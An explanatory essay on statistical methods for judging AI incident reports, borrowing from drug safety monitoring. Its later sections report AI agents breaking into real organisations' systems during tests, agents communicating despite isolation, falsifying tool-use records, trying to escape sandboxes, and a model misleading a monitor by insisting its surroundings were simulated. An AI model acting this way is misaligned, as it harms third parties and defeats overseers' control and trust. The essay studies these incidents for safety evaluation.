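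The 56 signals may still be real, since hardly anyone had tested them. The search took place in June 2023, when the newest had been in print for only about two years. Loke and colleagues also left out studies that tested a specific hypothesis, which might have done better. Still, a typical paper had seven citations, so other researchers were evidently willing to cite these signals without checking them.

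The evidence is mixed on whether larger ratios go with larger risks. Loke and colleagues describe a comparison of 125 side effects of six drugs in which RORs correlated only weakly with the results of systematic reviews. In another study, of 15 side effects, disproportionality measures agreed fairly well with observational research. But the researchers had chosen side effects already well enough established for European regulators to act on, which makes agreement more likely.

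At least one prominent signal turned out to be false. Early analyses found a disproportionate number of reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins. According to Hammad and colleagues, neither the US regulator's investigation nor later epidemiological studies found an increased risk.

Cutroneo and colleagues recommend the method for rare, unexpected reactions that drugs often cause, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. It does much worse with heart attacks and cancer, which are common without the drug. An AI agent deleting a company's database resembles torsade de pointes, because few such deletions have another explanation. Suicide and depression are more like heart attacks and cancer, since both are widespread among people who have never used a chatbot.

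Poor reporting makes published signals harder to judge. Fusaroli and colleagues cite reviews that found more than three-quarters of published analyses omitted details needed to repeat them, and about two-thirds overinterpreted their results. In response, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on the READUS-PV guideline, a checklist of 14 items plus four for the abstract. Researchers following it should explain why the analysis is worth doing, define cases and comparison reports, justify their choices, and say whether they read the individual reports. They should also present all results, discuss likely biases, and state whether others can obtain the data and code.

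READUS-PV covers how to report an analysis, not how to conduct one. Researchers could complete every item and still compare the wrong products. Hammad and colleagues add that nobody had tested the checklist on past analyses to see whether it would have reduced false alarms. The checklist would still be easy to adapt to AI, and its items on case definitions and comparison reports address choices that strongly affect the ratio.

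### No known use on AI incident data

No disproportionality analysis of AI incident reports appears to have been published as of October 2026. The closest work is *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which proposes a test for whether a system harms some groups of people more than others. It follows one system, such as software that decides on loans, rather than comparing products, and examines what share of the reports comes from each group. Because the test is sequential, the database's staff can check again as each report arrives without accumulating false alarms. But a group's share of the reports means little unless compared with its share of the applicants, so the analyst needs to know something about who uses the system. A group that complains more readily would also look more harmed.

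Data for an ordinary disproportionality analysis are limited. AI-enabled medical devices are a good place to start, because the US regulator already collects reports on them by device and type of problem. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reports (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death) for 36 devices, about 5% of the devices it examined. That is less than one injury per device on average, which leaves little to compare. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into 27 categories of problem, but recorded only whether each device had any report in a category, not the number of reports that the analysis would need.

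*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports, partly through a survey with questions about both the platform and the type of harm. Fifteen reports (8%) named Character.AI. If a tenth of all 185 reports described a particular type of harm, only 1.5 of the Character.AI reports would be expected to describe it. Survey respondents could also select several platforms, so an analyst would have to decide which one to attribute the harm to.

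### Each person as their own comparison

Another way to do without total usage is to look at when harm occurs in the lives of the people it affects. *Comparing Data-mining Algorithms Developed for Longitudinal Observational Databases* (2013) describes a method that compares a drug's ratio of observed to expected events between two periods, using the records of more than two million British patients. The self-controlled case series, which the statistician Paddy Farrington developed in the 1990s to study vaccines, goes further and includes only people who had the harmful event. The analyst checks whether their events fell disproportionately in the periods when they were exposed.

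Suppose 90 users of a coding agent each lost a file once. The developer observed each of them for 60 days on version A and then 30 days on version B. Fifty of the losses happened under A and 40 under B. If the version made no difference, about a third of the losses, or 30, should have fallen in B's period. When everyone has the same observation times, the estimate is

**rate ratio = (events on B ÷ days on B) ÷ (events on A ÷ days on A) = (40 ÷ 30) ÷ (50 ÷ 60) = 1.6.**

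Its 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.4.

Differences between people that stay constant cancel out, as in the earlier comparison of people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions. A careless user may be ten times as likely to lose a file as a careful one, but that factor multiplies the risk in both periods. If a user lost one file, the chance that it happened under B depends only on the version's effect and the length of each period. People who lost nothing add no information about timing, so the developer doesn't need their records.

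The developer does need session logs showing how much the 90 people used the product, but not logs for millions of users. If each person averaged one session a day on A and two on B, they had 60 sessions on each version. The 40 losses on B and 50 on A then give a rate ratio of 0.8 per session, and B looks safer.

The standard method relies on several assumptions:

- **The event doesn't change later exposure.** Suppose half of the 50 people who lost a file on A stopped using the product before B arrived. They would have no time on B to compare. With 25 losses left on A, the estimate would rise from 1.6 to 3.2.
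- **The event doesn't end the observation.** This rules out a straightforward analysis of suicide, although researchers have developed extensions for deaths.
- **Nothing else that affects the risk changes with the version.** A user who moves to B because a project has become harder would break this assumption, as would a change in safeguards on the same day.
- **An event is equally likely to enter the data in either period.** A new classifier or a publicised lawsuit can produce more cases after the switch without any more harm.
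- **The dates are right.** Abraham and colleagues note that AI incidents usually carry the date of the report, which may be days or months after the event. A harm that happened under A could then count against B.

If people can suffer the same harm more than once, one event must also not make the next more likely. If it does, the analyst should count only each person's first event.

### Moving users from one version to another

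To apply the method to AI, a developer would need an account identifier that persists across versions, a log of which version handled each session, and the date of each event. It would also have to keep those logs for the whole period and look for cases in the same way throughout, for example by running one classifier over all the affected users' transcripts. A developer could do this at least for harms that happen inside its product, but news databases can't supply the necessary data.

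If all users switched from version A to version B on the same day, evaluators could not separate the effect of the new version from that of anything else that began that week, such as exams or a new scam, even with perfect logs. More users would not help, because they would all have switched on the same day.

A staggered switch solves much of this. For example, the developer could move half of its users after four weeks and the other half after eight, choosing at random which half goes first.

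| Group | Events in weeks 1–4 | Events in weeks 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to B after week 4 | 40, on A | 60, on B |
| Moved to B after week 8 | 40, on A | 50, on A |

Events rose by 50% in the group that switched and by 25% in the group that stayed on A. The first group would probably have seen the same 25% rise without the switch, so version B's estimated effect is a ratio of 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2, or a 20% increase. If everyone had switched after week 4, the developer would have attributed the whole 50% to version B. These counts are far too small to establish a 20% increase, since the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 2.1, and the developer would need roughly ten times as many events to do so.

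A withdrawn update offers another comparison, because users go from the old version to the new one and back. For example, OpenAI had rolled back its flattering update to GPT-4o by 29 April, about a week after releasing it, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025). If harmful conversations rose after the release and fell after the rollback, a slow change in users or seasons would be unlikely to explain it. But criticism of the update spread in the same week, so the reporting probability may have risen and fallen too. A developer could avoid this problem by applying one classifier to every transcript from before, during and after the update, but a week is too short to reveal harms that take months to develop, such as dependence.

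## What can be concluded when reporting and confounding are unknown

An unknown reporting probability is an identification problem, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve it. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits a 1949 paper by Koopmans with first formalising the distinction between identification problems and chance variation. Koopmans asked what a researcher could not learn even from unlimited observations.

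### Many explanations for one count

A chatbot might have 10 reports per million sessions, and its developer might know only that somewhere between 1% and 50% of harmful events produce a report.

| Sessions | Reports | 95% interval for reports per million | Possible harmful events per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20 | 6.1 to 15.4 | 12 to 1,540 |
| 200 million | 2,000 | 9.6 to 10.4 | 19 to 1,040 |
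| 20 billion | 200,000 | 9.96 to 10.04 | 20 to 1,004 |

With 10,000 times as much data, the developer knows the report rate almost exactly, but the highest possible hazard rate is still 50 times the lowest. A hazard rate of 20 per million with half of the events reported would lead to the same expected number of reports as a rate of 100 per million with a tenth reported, or 1,000 per million with a hundredth reported.

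Bareinboim and Pearl state this as a formal test in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (2016). A quantity is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the analyst's assumptions and produce the same data also give the same value for it. In each of the three pairs above, the two models produce the same data but give different hazard rates, so the hazard rate isn't identifiable.

A developer that keeps all of version B's logs but only a random tenth of version A's can still calculate both hazard rates, because the chance of keeping a session depends only on the version. But if that chance also depends on whether harm occurred, Bareinboim and Pearl show that no method can recover the version's effect without stronger assumptions. Incident reports have this problem because people file them in response to something going wrong. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference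 with Missing Data* (2026) adds that when an outcome affects its own chance of going missing, evaluators generally can't determine that chance from the data either.

### Manski's bounds

Instead of picking one answer, an analyst can give the whole range that the data allow. Manski's method starts with no assumption at all about the missing records. Suppose a company has 10,000 complaints, and its staff have reviewed 8,000 of them and confirmed harm in 400. If none of the 2,000 unread complaints involves harm, the harmful share is 400 out of 10,000, or 4%. If all of them do, it is 2,400 out of 10,000, or 24%. In general,

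**lowest possible share = share reviewed × harmful share among those reviewed,**

**highest possible share = lowest possible share + share not reviewed.**

The range is always as wide as the share of complaints that staff haven't reviewed, here 20 percentage points. It would be just as wide if the company had ten times as many complaints and staff still hadn't reviewed a fifth of them.

Many researchers would assume that the unread complaints resemble the read ones and give a single figure of 5%. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It may be easier to defend the weaker assumption that the unread complaints are no worse on average, which is probably true if staff read the most alarming ones first. The share would then be between 4% and 5%. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe those conclusions,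 a trade-off Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

The usual objection is that such ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954 and later played it down for this reason. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) raises the same objection to worst-case bounds on causal effects, since these bounds often include zero. Manski answers that researchers who get a wide range should admit they can't draw the conclusion they wanted.

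The objection is serious for comparisons between versions, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a session had run on the other version. Suppose half of all sessions ran on version A and half on version B, every harm was recorded, and harm occurred in 4% of A's sessions and 2% of B's. If all sessions had run on A, harm would have occurred in at least 2% of them (half of 4%) and at most 52%. For B, the range is 1% to 51%. Moving everyone from A to B could therefore lower the rate by as much as 51 points or raise it by as much as 49. With two versions and a harm that either happens or doesn't, the range of possible changes is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

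Further assumptions can narrow the range. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records put patients' chance of survival under a treatment at 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1. If the three groups of patients would do equally well on that treatment, only 0.5–0.6 fits all three ranges. A developer could likewise combine ranges from regions where different shares of users had version B. Users in different countries may not be equally at risk, so the assumption of equal risk would be much safer for groups the developer had drawn at random.

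*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes applying Manski's bounds to AI incident databases. The bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. The paper doesn't try this on real incidents, and an analyst who did would have to supply that share. A company can't calculate it from complaints, even if it counts the unread ones, because nobody complains about some incidents.

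### When B's reported rate is half of A's

Suppose version B's reported rate is half of version A's, and set confounding aside for the moment. Then

**true ratio = reported ratio × (A's reporting probability ÷ B's reporting probability).**

If events in either version could be up to three times as likely to be reported as events in the other, the true ratio of B's hazard to A's lies between 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.17 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The data therefore don't show which version is safer.

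Chance widens the range a little. With 200 reports for A, 100 for B, and equal use of both, the range runs from 0.13 to 1.9. A hundred times as many reports would narrow it only to between 0.16 and 1.54.

It can be more useful to ask how large a difference in reporting would overturn the result. Here it is a factor of two, so someone who claims that B is safer needs reason to believe that A's events were less than twice as likely as B's to be reported. Reporting probably differs less between two versions of one product than between two countries' drug-monitoring systems, but a lawsuit that names version A could plausibly double its reports.

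The developer may have to choose a version anyway. Manski recommends the minimax-regret rule, which picks the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Suppose A's hazard is known to be 12 events per million sessions, which puts B's between 2 and 18. Choosing B could cause up to 6 extra events per million, and staying with A could allow up to 10, so the rule picks B. But if reporting could differ by a factor of four, B's hazard would be between 1.5 and 24. Choosing B could then cause up to 12 extra events, and staying with A could allow up to 10.5, so the rule would pick A. The choice therefore depends on the assumed limit on how much reporting differs, which can't be determined from the reports.

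### Auditing a random sample

A developer with telemetry can estimate the hazard without relying on reports. Suppose versions A and B each handled 1 million sessions about medication, with 200 reports of dangerous advice for A and 100 for B. Staff then read 100,000 randomly chosen sessions from each version, without knowing which version produced them, and find dangerous advice in 200 of A's and 180 of B's. B's rate is 0.9 times A's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.10.

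This range is much narrower than 0.17 to 1.5, and it requires no assumption about who files reports. The audit also shows that most of the apparent improvement came from a drop in reporting. It implies about 2,000 dangerous sessions under A and 1,800 under B, so 10% of dangerous sessions led to a report under A, compared with fewer than 6% under B.

The audit works because staff read a random sample of sessions, so the unread ones are no better or worse on average. Only sampling error remains, and reading more sessions reduces it. With 20,000 sessions per version, the interval would have been about 0.57 to 1.41. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) states more generally that identification problems improve only when researchers collect a different and better type of data, such as data with fewer missing records.

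Reading only the sessions a classifier flagged doesn't have this effect. Suppose staff read every flagged session and find 1,000 with dangerous advice under A and 500 under B.

| | Found among flagged sessions | Share the classifier catches | All dangerous sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| Version B, if the classifier works as well as on A | 500 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Version B, if the classifier misses more | 500 | 25% | 2,000 |

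Both rows for version B fit everything the staff have read. B might give dangerous advice half as often, or just as often but in a tone the classifier doesn't recognise. To find out which, the developer also has to read a random sample of the unflagged sessions, because any cases the classifier missed are among them.

Random audits work best for fairly common harms. In the earlier example with 100 cases of encouraged self-harm among 10 million transcripts, a random sample of 100,000 would contain one case on average. Audits also miss harm that happens outside the product and harm that reviewers can't recognise.

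### The E-value

An audit addresses differences in reporting, but the two versions may still have different users. Suppose the developer has recorded every harm and stratified on everything it knows about users, and B's harm rate is still half of A's. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, VanderWeele and Ding (2017) ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to produce the whole difference.

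The answer depends on how much more common the confounder is among one version's users and how much more likely it makes the harm. Call these two ratios *u* and *v*. The most that such a confounder can distort a comparison is

**bias factor = (u × v) ÷ (u + v − 1).**

If acute distress is twice as common among A's users as among B's and makes harm four times as likely, the bias factor is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. Correcting for it would raise B's ratio from 0.5 to at most 0.8, so under these assumptions distress can't explain the whole difference.

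The E-value is the answer when the two ratios are equal. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

**E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).**

If the ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first. B's 0.5 becomes 2, and the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A confounder could explain the difference if it was 3.4 times as common among A's users and made harm 3.4 times as likely, but not if both associations were weaker.

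VanderWeele and Ding get the same E-value, 3.4, for a study in which women who had breastfed for 6 to 12 months had half the odds of ovarian cancer. The study's 95% interval ran from 0.3 to 0.8. They recommend also calculating an E-value for the end nearer to 1, which is 1.8 here. They contrast this study with one of childhood leukaemia, where the ratio for breastfed children was 0.80. The statistical evidence for an association was stronger there, but the E-value was only 1.8. A large study can measure a small difference precisely even if modest confounding produced it.

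With an E-value of 3.4, one of the confounder's two associations can be weaker than 3.4 if the other is stronger. Srivastava and Sah, who also propose the E-value for incident data, describe it as requiring both to be that strong. But a confounder that was 2.5 times as common among A's users and made harm six times as likely would be enough. In the extreme case, where a harm happens only to people in acute distress, the ratio would be 0.5 if A had just twice B's share of such users.

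Critics object that the E-value is just the risk ratio in another form. A ratio of 0.5 always gives an E-value of 3.4, whether the analyst adjusted for ten confounders or none, and this doesn't show whether a strong enough confounder exists. Researchers may therefore report it automatically, and readers may mistake it for proof that a result is robust. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, a commentary that defends the method, recommends that researchers name the likely confounders and compare the E-value with associations that they or others have measured. For chatbots, this comparison isn't very reassuring, because in Anthropic's data on Claude, conversations with disempowerment potential were more than eight times as common on relationships and lifestyle as on software development. An unrecorded difference in what people talk about could easily have one association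 above 3.4.

The E-value also covers only confounding. VanderWeele and Ding say that analysts must consider measurement error, selection bias and missing data separately. If the ratio of 0.5 came from incident reports, a twofold difference in reporting rates would explain all of it without any confounder.

### Outcomes the version cannot affect

Analysts can also test for bias by checking an outcome that the version cannot affect, which medical researchers call a negative control. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a handbook chapter from an international network that studies health records, describes negative controls as a way to detect confounding, selection bias and measurement error.

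Suppose version B of a model has half as many reports of dangerous advice per session as version A, and also half as many reports of double billing. The model doesn't run the billing system, so both versions should have about the same rate of billing reports. B's lower rate suggests that its users report fewer problems of every kind, or that the developer counts its sessions differently. Similar billing rates would be mildly reassuring, but they couldn't rule out a difference in how often users recognise bad advice, because people notice when a company charges them twice and may not notice a wrong dose.

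The period before version B existed can serve as a negative control for confounding. The developer can compare the people who later moved to B with those who stayed on A, while both groups were still using A. Suppose the future B users already had 0.6 times the others' incident rate. B can't have caused that gap. If the gap would have stayed the same without B, then B itself multiplied the incident rate by 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83, a reduction of 17% instead of 50%. Manski calls this kind of assumption, known as "parallel trends", questionable. It would fail here if people moved to B just as their work was becoming easier.

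A negative control also needs enough events. With eight billing reports for each version and equal use, the ratio is 1, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. That is too wide to rule out the twofold bias the analyst is worried about.

### Do stable biases cancel?

Mengesha and colleagues claim that stable biases cancel out between two periods, "assuming a fixed measurement protocol". But a fixed protocol doesn't ensure this. The biases cancel only if the reporting probability, averaged over all the events that happened in each period, is the same in both. A database's staff can follow the same rules for two years while newspapers double their coverage of AI. The average can also change even if nobody's reporting habits change, as in the earlier example of hospital and home users.

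The bias also has to multiply the true number of events. Suppose a database receives 1,000 false reports every year, along with 100 genuine ones in the first year and 200 in the second. The total rises by only 9%, even though genuine reports double. Subtracting the first year's total from the second's removes the false reports and gives the correct increase of 100, but taking the ratio of the totals doesn't remove them. Even when the condition holds, a comparison of two periods can miss what happened within them. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method would show a spike and its reversal as a steady change.

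Stable reporting is a poor assumption for incidents involving AI agents in 2026. The summer's break-ins gave journalists and researchers a reason to look for similar cases, Anthropic began searching its past tests, and in September OpenAI widened what it reports. All three changes make a given event more likely to become public, even if the models are no more dangerous.

If public reports of agent incidents per session are four times as high in 2026 as in 2025, the hazard rose only if the probability that an incident is reported rose less than fourfold. Nobody outside the companies can currently put a limit on that rise. An assumed limit is easier to defend for autonomous vehicle collisions in California, where reporting is compulsory. A developer could check the assumption for its own chatbot by auditing a random sample of sessions from each year.

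### Carrying results to another setting

Even an unbiased comparison may hold only in the setting where it was made. Suppose a company randomly assigns versions A and B to users of its consumer app, and a hospital wants to know which version to adopt. Questions about doses make up 5% of those asked in the app and 60% of those asked in the hospital.

| Dangerous answers per 10,000 questions | Version A | Version B |
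|---|---|---|
| General questions | 4 | 2 |
| Dosing questions | 20 | 30 |
| All questions, with the app's mix | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| All questions, with the hospital's mix | 13.6 | 18.8 |

B gives 29% fewer dangerous answers in the app but would give 38% more with the hospital's questions. The hospital estimate requires both the app's experiment and the hospital's logs. The calculation is the same as in standardisation, except that each version's rates come from one setting and the mix of questions from another. Bareinboim and Pearl call this a transport formula, and they call the wider task of combining such sources data fusion. They warn that the common practice of averaging results across studies tends to blur the differences an analyst should be using.

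The formula assumes that a dosing question is as likely to get a dangerous answer in the hospital as in the app. To judge this, the analyst has to know how the settings differ and how each difference could affect harm. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* sets out the main possibilities. If hospital staff write more formally but this doesn't affect the answers, the app's result applies to the hospital without adjustment. If the settings differ only in the mix of questions, reweighting is enough, provided the hospital has recorded its mix. But if the hospital adds its own system prompt, the rates for each type of question may change too, and the new rates can't be estimated from the app's data alone.

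Conversation length is harder to handle because the version affects it. Bareinboim and Pearl show that the analyst would need to know how long conversations in the hospital run under each version, so version B would have to be in use there already. The method also fails if something unmeasured affects both length and harm, as the severity of a patient's illness probably does.

Bareinboim and Pearl consider the problem formally solved, in the sense that a known procedure can decide, for any diagram of causes and effects, whether a result from one setting holds in another. But someone has to draw the diagram, and Bareinboim and Pearl add that nobody can justify applying a result to a new setting without knowing what the two settings share and how they differ. Public incident records rarely contain that information. For example, a reader can't tell from an AIID entry alone whether a chatbot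 that failed in a consumer app was set up similarly to one used in a hospital.

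## Learning from single incidents and re-running them on other versions

A single verified report can show that a harm is possible, even when reporting rates and confounders are unknown. Sometimes it can also establish the cause, as Aronson and Hauben (2006) argued for medicine in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*. If a laboratory finds that a patient's kidney stone consists of a drug the patient has been taking, doctors can conclude that the drug caused the stone without a control group.

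Most reactions leave no such trace. Someone who has a heart attack a week after starting a new drug might have had it anyway, so doctors grade the evidence that the drug caused it. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* describes the WHO's scale for drug reactions. A link is "unlikely" if the timing doesn't fit, "possible" if the timing fits but so does another explanation, and "probable" if the timing fits and nothing else explains the event.

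Doctors can better judge whether a drug caused a reaction if they stop the drug and see whether the reaction goes away. Giving the drug again to see whether the reaction returns tells them even more, but it could hurt the patient, so this evidence is often missing. *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients* examined 52 reactions at an Ethiopian hospital. For 41 of them, the result of giving the drug again was unknown, and all but one of the 52 were rated only "possible" or "doubtful".

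If an agent's log contains the command that deleted a customer's database, the log can firmly establish the cause. A chatbot's transcript proves only what the chatbot wrote, so the chatbot's link to a user's suicide would usually rate no higher than "possible".

Unlike doctors, developers can restore a conversation to the moment before the harm and run the model from there a hundred times, without hurting anyone as long as the model's tools are disconnected.

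### What drug withdrawals show

Regulators have often acted on case reports alone or nearly alone. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) studied withdrawals between 1953 and 2013 and found that case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of the products. The share fell from 85% in the 1950s to 64% in the 1990s and 35% since 2000, though the last figure covers relatively few products.

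The fact that regulators withdrew a drug doesn't show that they were right to. Onakpoya and colleagues note that researchers often don't follow up doctors' anecdotal reports of a reaction with formal studies. Once a drug is off the market, nobody takes it, so a mistaken withdrawal is hard to discover.

Acting on weak evidence can be sensible. If doctors report a dozen unexplained liver failures in patients taking a sleeping pill, and several other pills work just as well, patients lose little by switching, even if the first pill turns out to be harmless. Users may lose even less when a developer rolls back a chatbot update, so a developer can reasonably do it after a few alarming transcripts. But the number of rollbacks would be a poor measure of how many updates were dangerous.

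### The vaping outbreak of 2019

A few cases can also reveal a mechanism, even when they involve many different products. In the summer of 2019, American hospitals began admitting people with severe lung injuries who had recently vaped. By February 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted 2,807 hospitalised patients or deaths, according to the case report *EVALI* (the name doctors gave the illness).

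No test could identify the illness, so the CDC defined it largely by exclusion. A confirmed case was someone who had vaped in the 90 days before symptoms began and had abnormal areas on a lung scan, but no infection or other plausible diagnosis. The definition named no brand or ingredient, which let investigators pool patients who had used very different products. *Analysis of Cannabinoid-Containing Fluids in Illicit Vaping Cartridges* reports that New York's state laboratory had tested 206 fluids from 61 patients by December 2019. Of these, 147 contained THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, and 59 contained nicotine.

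Investigators looked for a substance that the patients had in common, because many of the cartridges were counterfeit and counting cases by brand would have been of limited use. *Evaluation of Bronchoalveolar Lavage Fluid from Patients in an Outbreak* (Blount, Karwowski and colleagues, 2019) reported tests on fluid washed from the lungs of 29 patients. All the samples contained vitamin E acetate, an oily additive used to thicken THC products. According to *Review of Cases of E-Cigarette or Vaping Product Use-Associated Lung Injury (EVALI)*, 82% contained THC and 62% contained nicotine, while none contained the other suspected substances, such as plant oils and petroleum distillates.

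A follow-up study added a comparison group, because this result would mean little if healthy people also had vitamin E acetate in their lungs. *Inhalation Toxicology of Vaping Products and Implications for Pulmonary Health* reports that the substance was found in 48 of 51 patients and in none of 99 people without the illness. By the rule of three, it is probably present in fewer than about 3% of people like those 99.

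But the comparison group, made up of people who had never smoked, people who vaped only nicotine, and cigarette smokers, included no healthy people who vaped THC. The comparison can't separate vitamin E acetate from anything else common in illicit THC cartridges. Other evidence helped to distinguish it. Mice that inhaled vitamin E acetate developed fat-filled immune cells in their lungs, as many patients had. In Minnesota, officials found the substance in products from 11 of 12 patients but in none of ten products from 2018, before the outbreak.

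Ten products are too few to show that it was new. If a quarter of the cartridges on sale in 2018 had contained it, a random sample of ten would all test negative about 6% of the time. *Characteristics of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Products Used by Patients* therefore says only that it might have been a recent addition and calls for more tests.

Some findings didn't point to vitamin E acetate. Three of the 51 patients tested negative for it, and 31% of New York's THC fluids contained none. *E-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury* notes that a patient might test negative because they hadn't vaped for a long time, or because of how the doctor collected the lung fluid. The New York patients also supplied more than three vaping fluids each on average, so one fluid without vitamin E acetate doesn't rule out exposure from another. The review concludes that the lung samples considerably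 strengthened the case against vitamin E acetate but didn't establish it as the cause of every injury.

Investigators learned of the problem and found the patients through case reports, but they needed laboratory tests and a comparison group to identify the likely cause. People investigating AI incidents could look for a shared component in the same way. Ten chatbots with different names may use the same model, safety filter or search tool, and the same failure in all ten would suggest that the shared component is responsible. Investigators would also need to check how often that component appears in conversations where nothing went wrong.

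### How Anthropic found its four incidents

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In three incidents, Claude had been told to break into a fictional company inside a supposedly sealed test, but a misconfiguration gave it internet access and Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions, so a database that relied on victims' reports would have recorded neither.

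In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic explained that the AI agent it used in its first search for relevant transcripts had missed a batch. Staff found the batch in August while collecting material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%), and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

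Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts does not give a hazard rate, because most of the transcripts had little to do with the danger in question. Anthropic deliberately searched a wide range of material, including many non-cybersecurity tests, training runs and logs of subagents (agents that carry out part of another agent's task). A meaningful denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude was told to attack a target and mistakenly had internet access.

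Even the number of incidents depends on how an incident is defined. The four incidents took place in seven runs, because Claude attacked the same company in four runs of one test. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers three organisations in a single entry and dates it April to July, which leaves out the January incident. None of these counts includes another case, involving Claude Mythos 5, that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats that case separately because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

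The larger search may have missed some incidents. It found all four known ones, which is mildly reassuring, but a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like, which may have made them easier to find than unknown ones.

Using a model to read the transcripts also adds the risk that it will accept false claims in them. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The larger search did find this incident, but a similar model could be misled by another incident.

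### Experiments on a single transcript

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents, although the facts of the first three stayed the same. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because, in its written reasoning, Claude treated the real targets as part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model had written. It also blamed recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue.

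Much of the new evidence came from resampling. Researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen moment, change one thing, and run the model many times from that point to see whether its behaviour changes. This is like giving a patient the drug again, except that researchers can also test one factor at a time. The results below come from resampling Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name closely resembled the fictional target's.

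| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 still accessed or attacked the real company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Added an instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made almost none. Counting incidents could not have separated these two effects. However, the result is specific to this transcript, in which the model had already taken more than 1,800 actions on the task. Anthropic also cautions that edited transcripts and simulated tool replies can't fully reproduce the original environment.

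Resampling also corrected an encouraging comparison. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped by itself after recognising a real company. It warned that the incidents weren't a controlled experiment, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. When researchers later reran that model from the point where it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The original outcome may have been lucky, and anyone ranking the models by their incident reports would have credited the newest one for it.

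Close reading also taught investigators more about OpenAI's incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored, often because their own tasks were impossible. Agents had also falsified records of tool use in at least 7% of the transcripts, though only in small trials, so even complete logs may not show exactly what happened. An incident database could count all this as one event. But METR relied heavily on AI agents that sometimes made mistakes in its investigation, and it was not asked whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

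### Re-enacting the incidents on other models

Anthropic's search found the incidents, but Anthropic could not tell from them which model was most dangerous, because the models had run different tests a different number of times. To compare the models, it built simulated versions of the incidents and tested several models on the same kinds of scenario.

In one scenario, the model was given a security exercise it could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another scenario tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox during ordinary software work.

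| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rate for the security exercise comes from 150 runs. Mythos 5's 82% is so far above Opus 5's 31% and Mythos 5.1's 33% that chance can't explain the difference. Because Anthropic recorded every run, differences in reporting can't explain it either.

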